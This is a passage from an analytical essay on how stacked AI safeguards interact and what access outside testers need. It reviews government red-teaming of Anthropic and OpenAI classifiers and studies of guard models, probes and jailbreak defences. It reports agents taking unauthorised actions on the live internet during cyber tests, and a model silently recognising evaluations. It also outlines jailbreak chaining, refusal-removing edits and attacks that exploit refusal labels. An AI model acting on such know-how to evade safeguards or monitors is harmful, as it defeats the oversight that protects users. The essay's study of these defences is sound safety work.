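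Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, and found signs that it recognized tests without saying so at a rate of 6.5%. The model stated such suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%.

This could distort a study of safeguards. Suppose a monitor catches half of all covert actions. If a model acts covertly in 24.2% of runs, the monitor prevents about 12 covert actions per 100 runs. If the model recognises the test and the rate drops to 13.2%, the same monitor appears to prevent fewer than seven. The share it catches would still be half, unless the remaining covert actions are harder or easier to catch.

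Apollo Research is mainly concerned with models that deceive their users or developers, so its argument applies more to monitors for AI agents than to the classifiers that stop people misusing a chatbot. It also evaluates models for AI companies, so it has a stake in the access it recommends. It asks for access to the raw chain of thought, the model's internal activity, fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards, but not for the ability to turn each safeguard on or off separately.

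Its most useful proposal for interaction studies is parity of access. Outside evaluators should get the equivalent of any access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. A developer whose staff turn classifiers off one at a time would then have to let outsiders do the same.

### The programmes with the British and American institutes

Developers have already given outsiders much of this access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The work began as consultations and became continuous testing. Both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses before and after release.

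Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They used helpful-only versions to score how harmful an answer was. They also received prototypes of safeguards not yet in use, details of the architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and the detailed rules on prohibited content. Because they could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to getting through. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

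The testers found several kinds of weakness, including hidden instructions that misled the classifiers and disguised requests that the classifiers didn't recognise. They also built a system that improves attacks automatically. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. It didn't describe the new structure or give failure rates for the old and new ones, so readers can't tell whether the fault lay in one classifier or in how the parts interacted.

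OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day, is more explicit about turning safeguards off. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI disabled selected safeguards "to probe subcomponents of the system", turned off account bans and built custom configurations in response to what the testers found.

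| Access | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Use in an interaction study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less protected models | Completely unprotected and helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions with certain guardrails removed | Arms without refusal training |
| Partial protection | Several versions between unprotected and fully protected | Selected safeguards and account bans switched off | Arms with one safeguard missing |
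| Signals from safeguards | Live classifier scores | The monitor models' chain of thought | Finding requests that several safeguards miss |
| Documents | Architecture, known vulnerabilities, content rules | Safeguard design, biology rules | Choosing which pairs to test first |

UK AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers. The company acknowledges that real attackers, who don't have this access, would have a much harder time finding some of the failures.

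US CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a good example of protections that look adequate separately but fail together. It is weaker evidence for giving testers control of each safeguard, because US CAISI attacked the released product, although early access had helped it understand the architecture.

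Both governments confirmed the work in short notices. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the two companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the American institute found security issues. Both notices refer readers to the companies' posts for more, so most of what the public knows about these independent tests comes from the companies themselves.

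### What developers have granted since

The best comparison across companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. The institute surveyed developers on the deepest access they had given any outside evaluator before their latest release. OpenAI and Meta reported giving a helpful-only or base model with no filters. Google DeepMind reported giving a model with its filters disabled, and explained that it removes the ones relevant to each evaluator's field. The published table has no answer from Anthropic. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had commissioned no outside tests.

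None of them chose either of the two deepest options, fine-tuning without safety restrictions and direct access to the model's activity or weights. So UK AISI's request for fine-tuning and Apollo's request for access to internal activity had apparently not been met, at least before release.

The survey also had no option for switching safeguards off one at a time. "Filters disabled" could mean one switch for all the filters or a separate switch for each, and testers would need separate switches to study how the filters interact. The European code of practice has a similar gap. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, adequate access includes the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. That would give testers the unprotected version, but not versions with only some of the safeguards on.

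Outside testers' access hasn't grown steadily. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind reported in the previous survey round that it gave one evaluator more than three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the longest period was between two and three weeks. Z.ai had reported giving a Chinese state research academy helpful-only access to an earlier model.

UK AISI's arrangement with OpenAI continued. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, for GPT-5.5, UK AISI again received safeguard prototypes, the design of the monitoring system and the monitors' chain of thought. The GPT-5.5 system card also describes outside biology researchers who used versions of the model with fewer refusals and no content filtering. For Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI tested unreleased versions and could read the full chain of thought in its work on misalignment. These arrangements, like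 the grey-box access that OpenAI later gave Astra's red-teamers, provide part of what testers need to study how safeguards interact.

### No published interaction

Neither company's account of the 2025 programmes gives failure rates with individual safeguards on and off. The institutes' notices and the Future of Life Institute's summaries of the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 system cards don't give them either. The institutes may have privately measured how the safeguards interact, but no published figure has turned up.

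OpenAI does report one conclusion about how its safeguards work together. By the end of the intensive testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full moderation system, and it set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban, so account enforcement would back up the classifiers. That is plausible, but OpenAI had turned the bans off, so the testers couldn't see how soon a ban would follow the flags or whether an attacker could carry on from a new account. Checking this would take another arm of the experiment, with bans switched on.

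The institutes were probably close to being able to run a full four-arm study. If they attacked an unprotected model, one with refusal training, and one with both refusal training and classifiers, they had three of the four arms. The fourth is a helpful-only model with the classifiers on, and both companies had the components for it.

There was a sensible reason not to measure how the layers interacted. The purpose of the testing was to find flaws and fix them quickly, and a developer making repairs gets more use from a working attack than from a ratio. Each repair also changed the stack, so a measured interaction would soon have been out of date.

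The precedent shows that developers can give outsiders this access and that the outsiders will find real flaws. It doesn't show how many of those flaws they would have missed without the access. Anthropic says that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, but it doesn't describe a comparable team that worked without it. OpenAI calls testing of the complete product "especially beneficial" because it revealed configuration faults that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only one safeguard at a time could easily have missed those faults.

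### Are government testers a special case?

A developer could accept all of this and still limit such access to government institutes. Anthropic stresses governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Government institutes also have no competing product to sell, and they can protect secrets. UK AISI follows state security procedures, limits each project to a named list of staff and uses code names for the companies. OpenAI did custom engineering for its work with UK AISI and could hardly repeat that for dozens of university groups.

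This is a good reason to limit the number of testers, but not to require that they all be government employees. Private evaluators already receive helpful-only models with the filters off, and turning safeguards back on one at a time makes the model less useful for causing harm.

Government status doesn't prevent accidents either. In July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access allowed and the developers' classifiers deliberately disabled. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in ten of them. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet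 controls, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test designs. Private testers could adopt the same precautions, though they might not have the help that UK AISI got from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Relying on governments also exposes the testing to politics. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, something it had not done with earlier models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models and their safeguards. But he told reporters that a country relying on someone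 else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Fully independent private testers are harder to find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that US CAISI, UK AISI and the nonprofit METR had no financial ties to the company. It said only that Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio had no governance ties. Even if payment doesn't depend on the results, an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

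The two government institutes meet the financial criterion, but OpenAI says they prefer to keep the full findings of some tests private. A customer may therefore never learn whether a product's safeguards back each other up, even if one of the institutes has measured it. METR also meets the criterion and publishes its own reports, but it didn't evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

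## Can the whole be predicted from its parts, or the parts from the whole?

There seem to be no published figures on how safeguards interact in commercial stacks, so the best measurements come from researchers who built their own stacks around public models. They could run every arm of an experiment, including the one with no safeguards, without a developer's permission. Their results test two shortcuts that, if they worked, would make interaction studies unnecessary. The first is to measure each safeguard alone and calculate how the stack will perform. The second is to measure the whole stack and infer what each safeguard contributes.

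### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed published the most detailed of these experiments in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to attack, and then repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often. Five of the safeguards only block: the guard model, two filters (one for improbable text and one for unusual characters), and two probes (one at an early layer of the network and one in the middle). The cautious system prompt and the majority vote over altered copies of a request (the "voting safeguard") change what the model generates.

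The attacks used 100 harmful requests from a public test set in three independent runs, so most of the rates below come from 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model as their main target because safeguards have to fail sometimes before anyone can measure whether they fail together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed first tested whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same harmful requests when the attacker tailors prompts to each. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that exactly the same requests got through. Much of this correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than because the safeguards share a blind spot. Repeated runs of one attack with no safeguards gave a similar correlation of 0.62. After Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for the differences between requests, 71%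 of the average correlation between the pairs disappeared.

An exact formula covers the case in which both safeguards see the same prompt. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of prompts that get past each safeguard, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two safeguards misses 20% of prompts. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the pair misses 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. The second safeguard still helps, but the pair misses three times as many prompts as someone who assumed independence would expect.

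The formula can't supply the failure rate of the assembled stack, because it assumes a fixed prompt and a real attacker adapts.

### Predicting the assembled stack

A developer who hasn't attacked the whole stack could still predict how it behaves from tests of each safeguard alone. The developer would predict that a harmful request gets through the stack only if it got through every safeguard separately, and that the stack refuses any harmless prompt that at least one safeguard refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared these predictions with what the assembled stack did.

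| What they measured | Most restrictive safeguard alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, all seven safeguards, Vicuna | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful requests answered, six safeguards without the guard model, Vicuna | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Harmful requests answered, the same six, Llama 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven, Vicuna | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

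The top row is not very informative, because the guard model brings every figure close to zero. Without the guard model, the stack around Vicuna failed on 57% of the harmful requests, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests. The six safeguards together still did better than the best single one, but the improvement was less than half what a developer would have calculated from those tests.

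Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards interacting. The randomness of the attack could explain much of it, though. On the unprotected model, the attack succeeded on 0.74 of requests, and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.62. The formula above then gives the share of requests on which two such runs would both succeed:

0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

The same method would predict a failure rate of 0.67 for two safeguards that do nothing, although the true rate is 0.74. That error of 0.07 is about as large as the gaps of 0.07 to 0.09 that Alotaibi and Ahmed found for four pairs of safeguards. Requiring success in six separate runs would lower the prediction further. Their result is a good reason not to predict a stack's failures from separate attacks, but it is weak evidence that these safeguards undermine each other.

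The result for harmless prompts is much stronger evidence of an interaction. Nobody was searching for prompts that worked, so luck in the search played no part, and the gap was identical in all three runs. Vicuna without safeguards refused 8 of the 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including the 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which are meant to provoke unnecessary refusals.

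The most likely cause is the combination of the two safeguards that change what the model generates. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program on her computer. With only the cautious system prompt, the model might still recognize that the question is harmless. With only the voting safeguard, it might understand most of the copies despite their altered characters. With both, it has to interpret damaged text while following instructions to be careful, and it may refuse most of the copies.

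Safeguards that only block prompts can't produce this effect, because a filter that lets a prompt through leaves it unchanged, and the next filter judges the same text as it would alone. The effect also appears without the guard model, since the other six safeguards refused 82 harmless prompts when 56 were predicted. A run with only the system prompt and the voting safeguard switched on would show whether those two cause it.

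### The arm with no safeguards

Most of the experiment's practical lessons depend on knowing what the unprotected model would have done. The table shows two safeguards under two kinds of attack. The long attack tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each harmful request, and the short one tried 24.

| Safeguard | Success of the long attack | Success of the short attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
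| System prompt that encourages refusals | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Under the long attack, the guard model seems to be the only one of the seven worth using. The short attack got past it far more often than the long one did, with a thirtieth of the effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed still consider the guard useful because about 81% of the short attack's attempts failed against it, but 78% failed against the unprotected model, so the guard accounts for little of that failure rate. The comparison may understate the guard's contribution somewhat, since attacks on a protected model started from prompts that the attack on the unprotected model had already found.

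The system prompt, by contrast, didn't help against the long attack but cut the short attack's success by about two-thirds. A developer who tested only with the long attack would keep the guard and drop the system prompt, while one who tested only with the short attack might do the opposite. Each safeguard may make up for the other's weakness, but finding out would require running both attacks against the two safeguards together.

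Without the unprotected arm, even a perfect correlation between two safeguards' failures can mislead. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 shared attack prompts. Both passed along the model's own answers every time, so they failed on exactly the same prompts. A researcher who saw only the correlation could easily conclude that they have the same blind spot.

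A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The protected model's record of successes and failures had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's.

### Monitors that repeat the model's refusals

Karne found a similar overlap in September 2026 with newer and larger models and without an attacker. Of his 647 harmful requests, Gemma answered 340 at least once in eight attempts when the wording was indirect, 71 when direct and 12 when blunt.

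Karne had the answers graded against the original request, because an indirect request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were softened. For 297 of these, two independent graders found at least one harmful answer.

The monitors flagged a larger share of requests as the wording got blunter, but monitoring Gemma was least necessary for the blunt requests. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models, flagged 40% of the indirect requests, 89% of the direct ones and 99% of the blunt ones.

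In Karne's data, Qwen3Guard missed 11% of all the direct requests but 31% of the 71 that Gemma answered. Assuming a model without refusal training would have answered every request, the two safeguards together let through more than two and a half times as many direct requests as their separate rates predict. For the indirect wordings, they let through only about 20% more than predicted, because Qwen3Guard missed most of those requests whether or not Gemma answered them.

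Adding more monitors didn't help much. Karne held each combination to the same 1% false-alarm rate. When either monitor could flag a request, no pair did better than the best single monitor. All seven together let through 184 of the 344 requests, while the best one alone let through 153. Averaging two monitors' scores did better than the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133.

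Karne attributes this to monitors missing the same requests, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more together than their separate rates predicted. But the excess was never large, and the pair with the largest missed 203 requests when 180 were predicted. The false-alarm limit probably contributed as much, because each monitor in a pair needs a stricter threshold to keep the pair's false alarms within 1%.

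Training can also reduce the overlap. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. Of the unseen test requests that Gemma would answer, it then caught 89%, up from 24%. False alarms on harmless questions containing violent words also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%, though a different training mix brought that down to 4.8%. Knowing why two safeguards overlap can therefore help a developer fix the overlap, which a failure rate for the whole stack wouldn't do.

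### The same defence on different models

Calculating a stack's performance from its parts would also require each part to have a stable effect. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences, one at a time, on six small open models. Every model already refused most harmful questions, so each test in effect stacked two safeguards, the model's own refusals and the added defence.

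The effects varied widely. A safety instruction called PriorityGoal cut the share of harmful questions that a DeepSeek model accepted from 18% to 7.5%, but raised Llama 3.1's share from 7.5% to 26%. Having Llama restate each question in its own words before answering raised the share to 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase often keeps the harmful intent. Karne's results suggest that the paraphrase may also soften the wording, making the model less likely to refuse.

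Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was the most reliable at stopping harmful answers. With it, none of the six models accepted more than 8.5% of harmful questions. But Mistral also completely refused 81% of a set of harmless questions containing sensitive words, up from 0.4% without Self-Defend.

In about a third of the combinations, the defended model accepted more harmful questions than the undefended one. Some of these increases must be noise, because DeepSeek's acceptance rate rose by two percentage points with Llama Guard, which only inspects finished answers and so shouldn't be able to make a model more compliant. The increases for Llama 3.1 are too large to dismiss as noise.

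Even defences of the same general type can have very different effects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter for improbable text led to complete refusals of more than 40% of ordinary harmless questions on all six models. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter of the same general type blocked none of their 100 harmless prompts. The two groups used different prompts and presumably different thresholds, so combining one group's figure with the other's would give a developer a meaningless prediction.

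### Safeguards added during training

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compares safeguards added during training. It uses several versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, that a project had already published. The versions differ in their use of four safeguards: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful text, and adding examples of refusals.

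The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then repeated the test after editing the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. The comparison shows how much of a model's safety depends on a single internal signal, though it doesn't show the effect of removing one training method.

Before the edit, the version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but it stopped refusing many of them afterward. The version with all four ingredients changed least. A tester who saw only the original versions would probably have preferred the one with filtering and rewriting, and could not have seen how fragile its refusals were.

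Four of the versions also form a small factorial design. All four use filtering and rewriting; one adds nothing else, one adds tags, one adds refusal examples, and one adds both. The design therefore includes the version that a developer's ordinary checkpoints leave out. Agnihotri and colleagues compare the versions but don't calculate an interaction, and 50 harmful prompts per version would reveal only a large interaction. They also count refusals rather than harmful answers, so a reply that isn't a refusal counts the same whether it is useless or dangerous.

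Customers of a proprietary model can't make this edit, but a developer or a tester with deep access could use it to check whether several training methods provide different kinds of protection. The answer may differ between models, since the same edit removed many of Llama 3.3's refusals and none of Qwen3's.

### Layers that do complement each other

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) examined 19 attacks and 15 defences. They combined defences of the same type, and also combined input filters, changes to the prompt and output filters. No single defence was best in every case, but they report that well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness.

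They were also more selective than Alotaibi and Ahmed. Before testing safety, they discarded the defences and combinations that most damaged a model's ordinary answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept all seven of their safeguards, including a system prompt that on its own made Vicuna refuse 39 of 100 harmless prompts. This difference may largely explain why the two studies give such different impressions of layering.

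Luo and Han gave competing attacks the same number of attempts, which matters because safeguards fail more often when attackers can keep trying. When they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, Vicuna answered 58% within five attempts and 98% within 80, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5% and 9%. A safeguard's failure rate is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts, and rates based on different numbers of attempts can't safely be multiplied. Their attacks also came from a fixed list, chosen for how well they worked on undefended models, so an attacker who designs prompts for a particular combination of safeguards might do better.

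*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) found that pairing defences that make a model generally more cautious usually made it safer but left it answering fewer questions. Other combinations gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness.

The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, because it concerns safeguards built for a commercial product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the company's earlier system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers found exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The pair could fail even when each classifier worked well, because neither evaluated the prompt and the answer together.

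Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could be luck. Even a real difference might not come from reading the whole exchange, because the new classifier also used a larger model to judge answers, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude.

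A later version combines a probe inside Claude with an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the two pick up partly different signals, so together they can be more robust than either alone. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got this system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, which Anthropic measured by running the classifiers in the background without acting on their output. This is essentially verdict logging.

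This seems to conflict with Karne's finding that probes and guard models often missed the same requests. But Karne tested monitors that different groups had designed separately, while Anthropic trained its probe and classifier to work as one system. Karne's retraining experiment also shows how much the requests a monitor misses depend on its training examples. Whether two safeguards complement each other probably depends more on how developers train and combine them than on whether one reads text and the other internal activity.

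### How far replicas speak for commercial stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed state that their study does not establish the same structure in frontier models, proprietary stacks, or conversations with several turns. Their results on a second model support that caution. The difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the shared vulnerability on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2. When they compared results on identical prompts, the voting safeguard made Vicuna safer but gave Llama 2 no clear benefit. Because the results differ this much between two models of the same size, their exact values are unlikely to apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

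Commercial developers also have strong reasons to avoid the most extreme failure, since no company could sell a general assistant that refused 83% of harmless requests like those in the test. A smaller version of the same interaction could still exist in a commercial stack, for instance between a cautious system prompt and Astra's stricter refusal boundary, because both change what the model writes. The replica is a reason to test that pair early, but it can't be used to estimate what testers would find.

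The method used on the replicas also works worst on the strongest stacks. With all seven safeguards around Llama 2, none of the 300 attacks succeeded. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, but testers have no failures to study to learn how the safeguards interact. Anthropic's testers needed hundreds of thousands of queries to find a handful of serious vulnerabilities. To get enough failures to compare, a tester has to switch off the strongest safeguards, and only the developer can allow that on a proprietary stack.

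Karne's overlap is more likely than some other findings to carry over to proprietary systems, because it appeared with all seven monitors, with requests from three separate collections and with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-32B, the best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The guards include recent models that companies can download and use, one with 120 billion weights. A proprietary classifier might avoid the problem if its developer trained it on varied wordings, and verdict logging would show whether it does.

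Replicas also let researchers find mistakes in a method before testing a commercial stack, where time with the developer's staff is scarce. Alotaibi and Ahmed learned from theirs that one repeated run isn't enough to judge whether two safeguards fail together, and that a study needs an arm with no safeguards. Open pipelines, including the one McKenzie and colleagues built, also let others repeat and criticise the work.

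### What each camp can claim

People who favour testing the finished product can point to the 23 harmless prompts that only the assembled stack refused. Nobody could have found them by testing the safeguards separately, however much access the developer gave, so someone has to test the stack that customers use.

But that test doesn't show how much the result depends on any one layer. With all seven safeguards around Vicuna in place, the failure rate was 0.02. Removing the guard model raised it to 0.57. An outsider who attacked only the complete stack would have seen just the first figure and might reasonably have concluded that the layers were backing each other up. The advocates of deeper access are right that a customer would want to know the second figure, and that no number of additional attacks on the complete stack would have revealed it.

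Developers who want confidentiality can fairly say that outsiders worked out much of the method without access to trade secrets. But the replicas can't show that the developers' own stacks have no such dependency. Anthropic published its finding that separate prompt and answer classifiers shared a weakness, along with the results for the replacement, so a developer can report something about how its safeguards work together while keeping the classifiers private.

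## Does access or disclosure create more risk than it removes?

Anthropic already had a replacement when it published the weakness in its old classifiers, but an outsider who measures how the layers of a deployed model's safeguards interact may find weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Attackers could learn from her results. She could also lose or steal confidential material, and a model running without its safeguards could do damage during the test. These dangers call for different precautions, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

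### What attackers gain from knowing the design

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Security engineers have since applied this principle well beyond ciphers. Companies struggle to keep a design secret for long, and a design that many people have examined tends to have fewer hidden faults.

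The principle applies imperfectly to learned classifiers, because a classifier has no separate key. A developer can change a stolen key in seconds, but replacing a classifier means training a new one, which will probably repeat many of the old one's mistakes if it is trained on the same examples. A classifier also reveals a little about where its boundary lies every time it accepts or rejects a request, whereas a good cipher reveals almost nothing about its key, however many messages an eavesdropper collects.

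Secrecy therefore gives a classifier some protection, and McKenzie and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. On an open pipeline with one filter for prompts and another for answers, their attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attacker could see which stage had blocked each attempt. An attack they developed on a substitute pipeline, without interacting with the target, succeeded on 33%.

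The two attacks differed in other ways, so the gap of 38 percentage points doesn't measure the value of hiding that information. The more successful attack took 507 hours of processor time to develop, compared with 15 for the other. The substitute pipeline also used a different model and simpler instructions for its filters. To save time, the researchers chose among their transferred attacks by checking them against the target's individual components, which an attacker who sees only the joint result couldn't do. The 33% might have been higher with more computing time, or lower without that shortcut.

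Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on secrecy alone if a third of harmful requests can get through without it. McKenzie and colleagues had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. That strictness should have made the filters harder to beat. They also report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working on one component at a time. However, they expect their transferred attack to fail against classifiers that check an answer while the model is still writing it, as some commercial classifiers do.

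They recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever safeguard caused it. Anthropic's refusal markers instead distinguish refusals caused by a classifier. Removing the markers would take away something useful to customers, whose programs can use them to detect that a classifier stopped a request and send it to another model. The developer could switch models itself and show the details only to approved testers, as OpenAI did with Astra's red-teamers.

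Response times can also reveal which stage blocked a request. To prevent this, McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. This wastes some computing power, but the developer would then have every safeguard's decision on every request and would only need to store those decisions to log verdicts. The same change could hide from the public which safeguards flagged a request and record that information for a tester.

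Publishing a study's results gives attackers much less help than labelling every refusal with the stage that caused it. Labels let an attacker keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past one stage, then start on the next. A published failure rate suggests where to begin but gives no further feedback. The 71% figure is evidence about labelled refusals, so it does not support suppressing a study's summary results.

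### What could leak through testers

Hurel and colleagues use a grid to rate how much each of eight types of outside access contributes to each of eight risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The ratings draw on published research, reported incidents and discussions with experts. The table shows the parts of the grid that matter most for studying safeguards.

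| Type of access | Model theft | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access outlasting the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools and filters around the model | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
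| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

The grid gives ordinary queries a "high" rating for getting past safeguards, although every customer can send them. It shows what someone could do with each type of access, but not how much risk a tester would add to the risk from customers, so it isn't enough to decide whether a particular study is worth doing.

It is more useful for comparing two ways of running a study. A tester who only switches classifiers on and off needs the access in the top three rows, where the risk of theft is rated medium at most. This assumes the developer treats switching a classifier as a change to a filter, not to the model. A tester who wants to find out why two safeguards overlap may need to read the model's internal activity, which carries a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure.

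There is little public evidence of leaks through outside testers. Apart from Meta's LLaMA, the leaks that Hurel and colleagues describe mostly involve other insiders and suppliers. A contractor left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI, though there is no sign that anyone misused it. Thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy its customers' data. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres.

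None of these people was testing a model's safeguards. But Hurel and colleagues also warn that companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of cases involving testers is only weak evidence that testers pose little risk. The examples suggest that developers should worry about open folders and stolen logins as well as spies.

#### Ways to limit leaks

Structured access suits most interaction studies. The tester works through a controlled interface with a switch for each safeguard, while the model and classifiers stay on the developer's servers. She can run every combination, adapt her attacks and receive the verdict logs. The developer has to build and maintain the switches, and the tester has to trust that they work. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting API access to prevent model theft, but a limit low enough to do that could also stop the study, because an adaptive attack on a full set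 of safeguards may need more than a million queries.

On-site work allows studies that are hard to do through an interface, such as changing a model's internal activity or watching how human reviewers decide on account bans. Tlaie and Farrell prefer it for security because the developer keeps full control of the model's weights and data. They don't think governments could require it everywhere yet, since some countries would see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty, but a developer can still invite testers. The main drawbacks are travel, supervision and the small number of people who can take part.

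Accounts that expire automatically prevent other people from using a forgotten login. They work well for a study with a fixed end date, but make it harder to retest after the developer changes a classifier. A short renewal would solve this. Expiry does not protect transcripts the tester has already downloaded. Hurel and colleagues suggest environments from which nobody can export data, though the tester would then have to bring her own grading software inside or use the developer's.

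Audit logs help investigators trace a leak, though they can't stop one. If the logs record which safeguards were on for each prompt, the tester can also check afterwards that the classifier really was off. Tlaie and Farrell recommend logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a digital fingerprint of the model so that nobody can substitute another version. But with these logs, the developer can read the tester's prompts and could train on them.

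Secure enclaves could avoid that problem. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. A tester could send secret prompts to a secret classifier without either side seeing the other's material. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect such inputs, but wrote in 2025 that it was unknown whether enclaves could run models with billions of parameters. McKenzie and colleagues expect most safeguard models to be smaller than the models they protect, so enclaves may become practical for testing one classifier before they become practical for testing a whole stack.

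### Harm during the tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each reported that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Those tests measured what the models could do, not how their safeguards interact, but a study of the safeguards on AI agents would include very similar test runs, with most of the safeguards switched off.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

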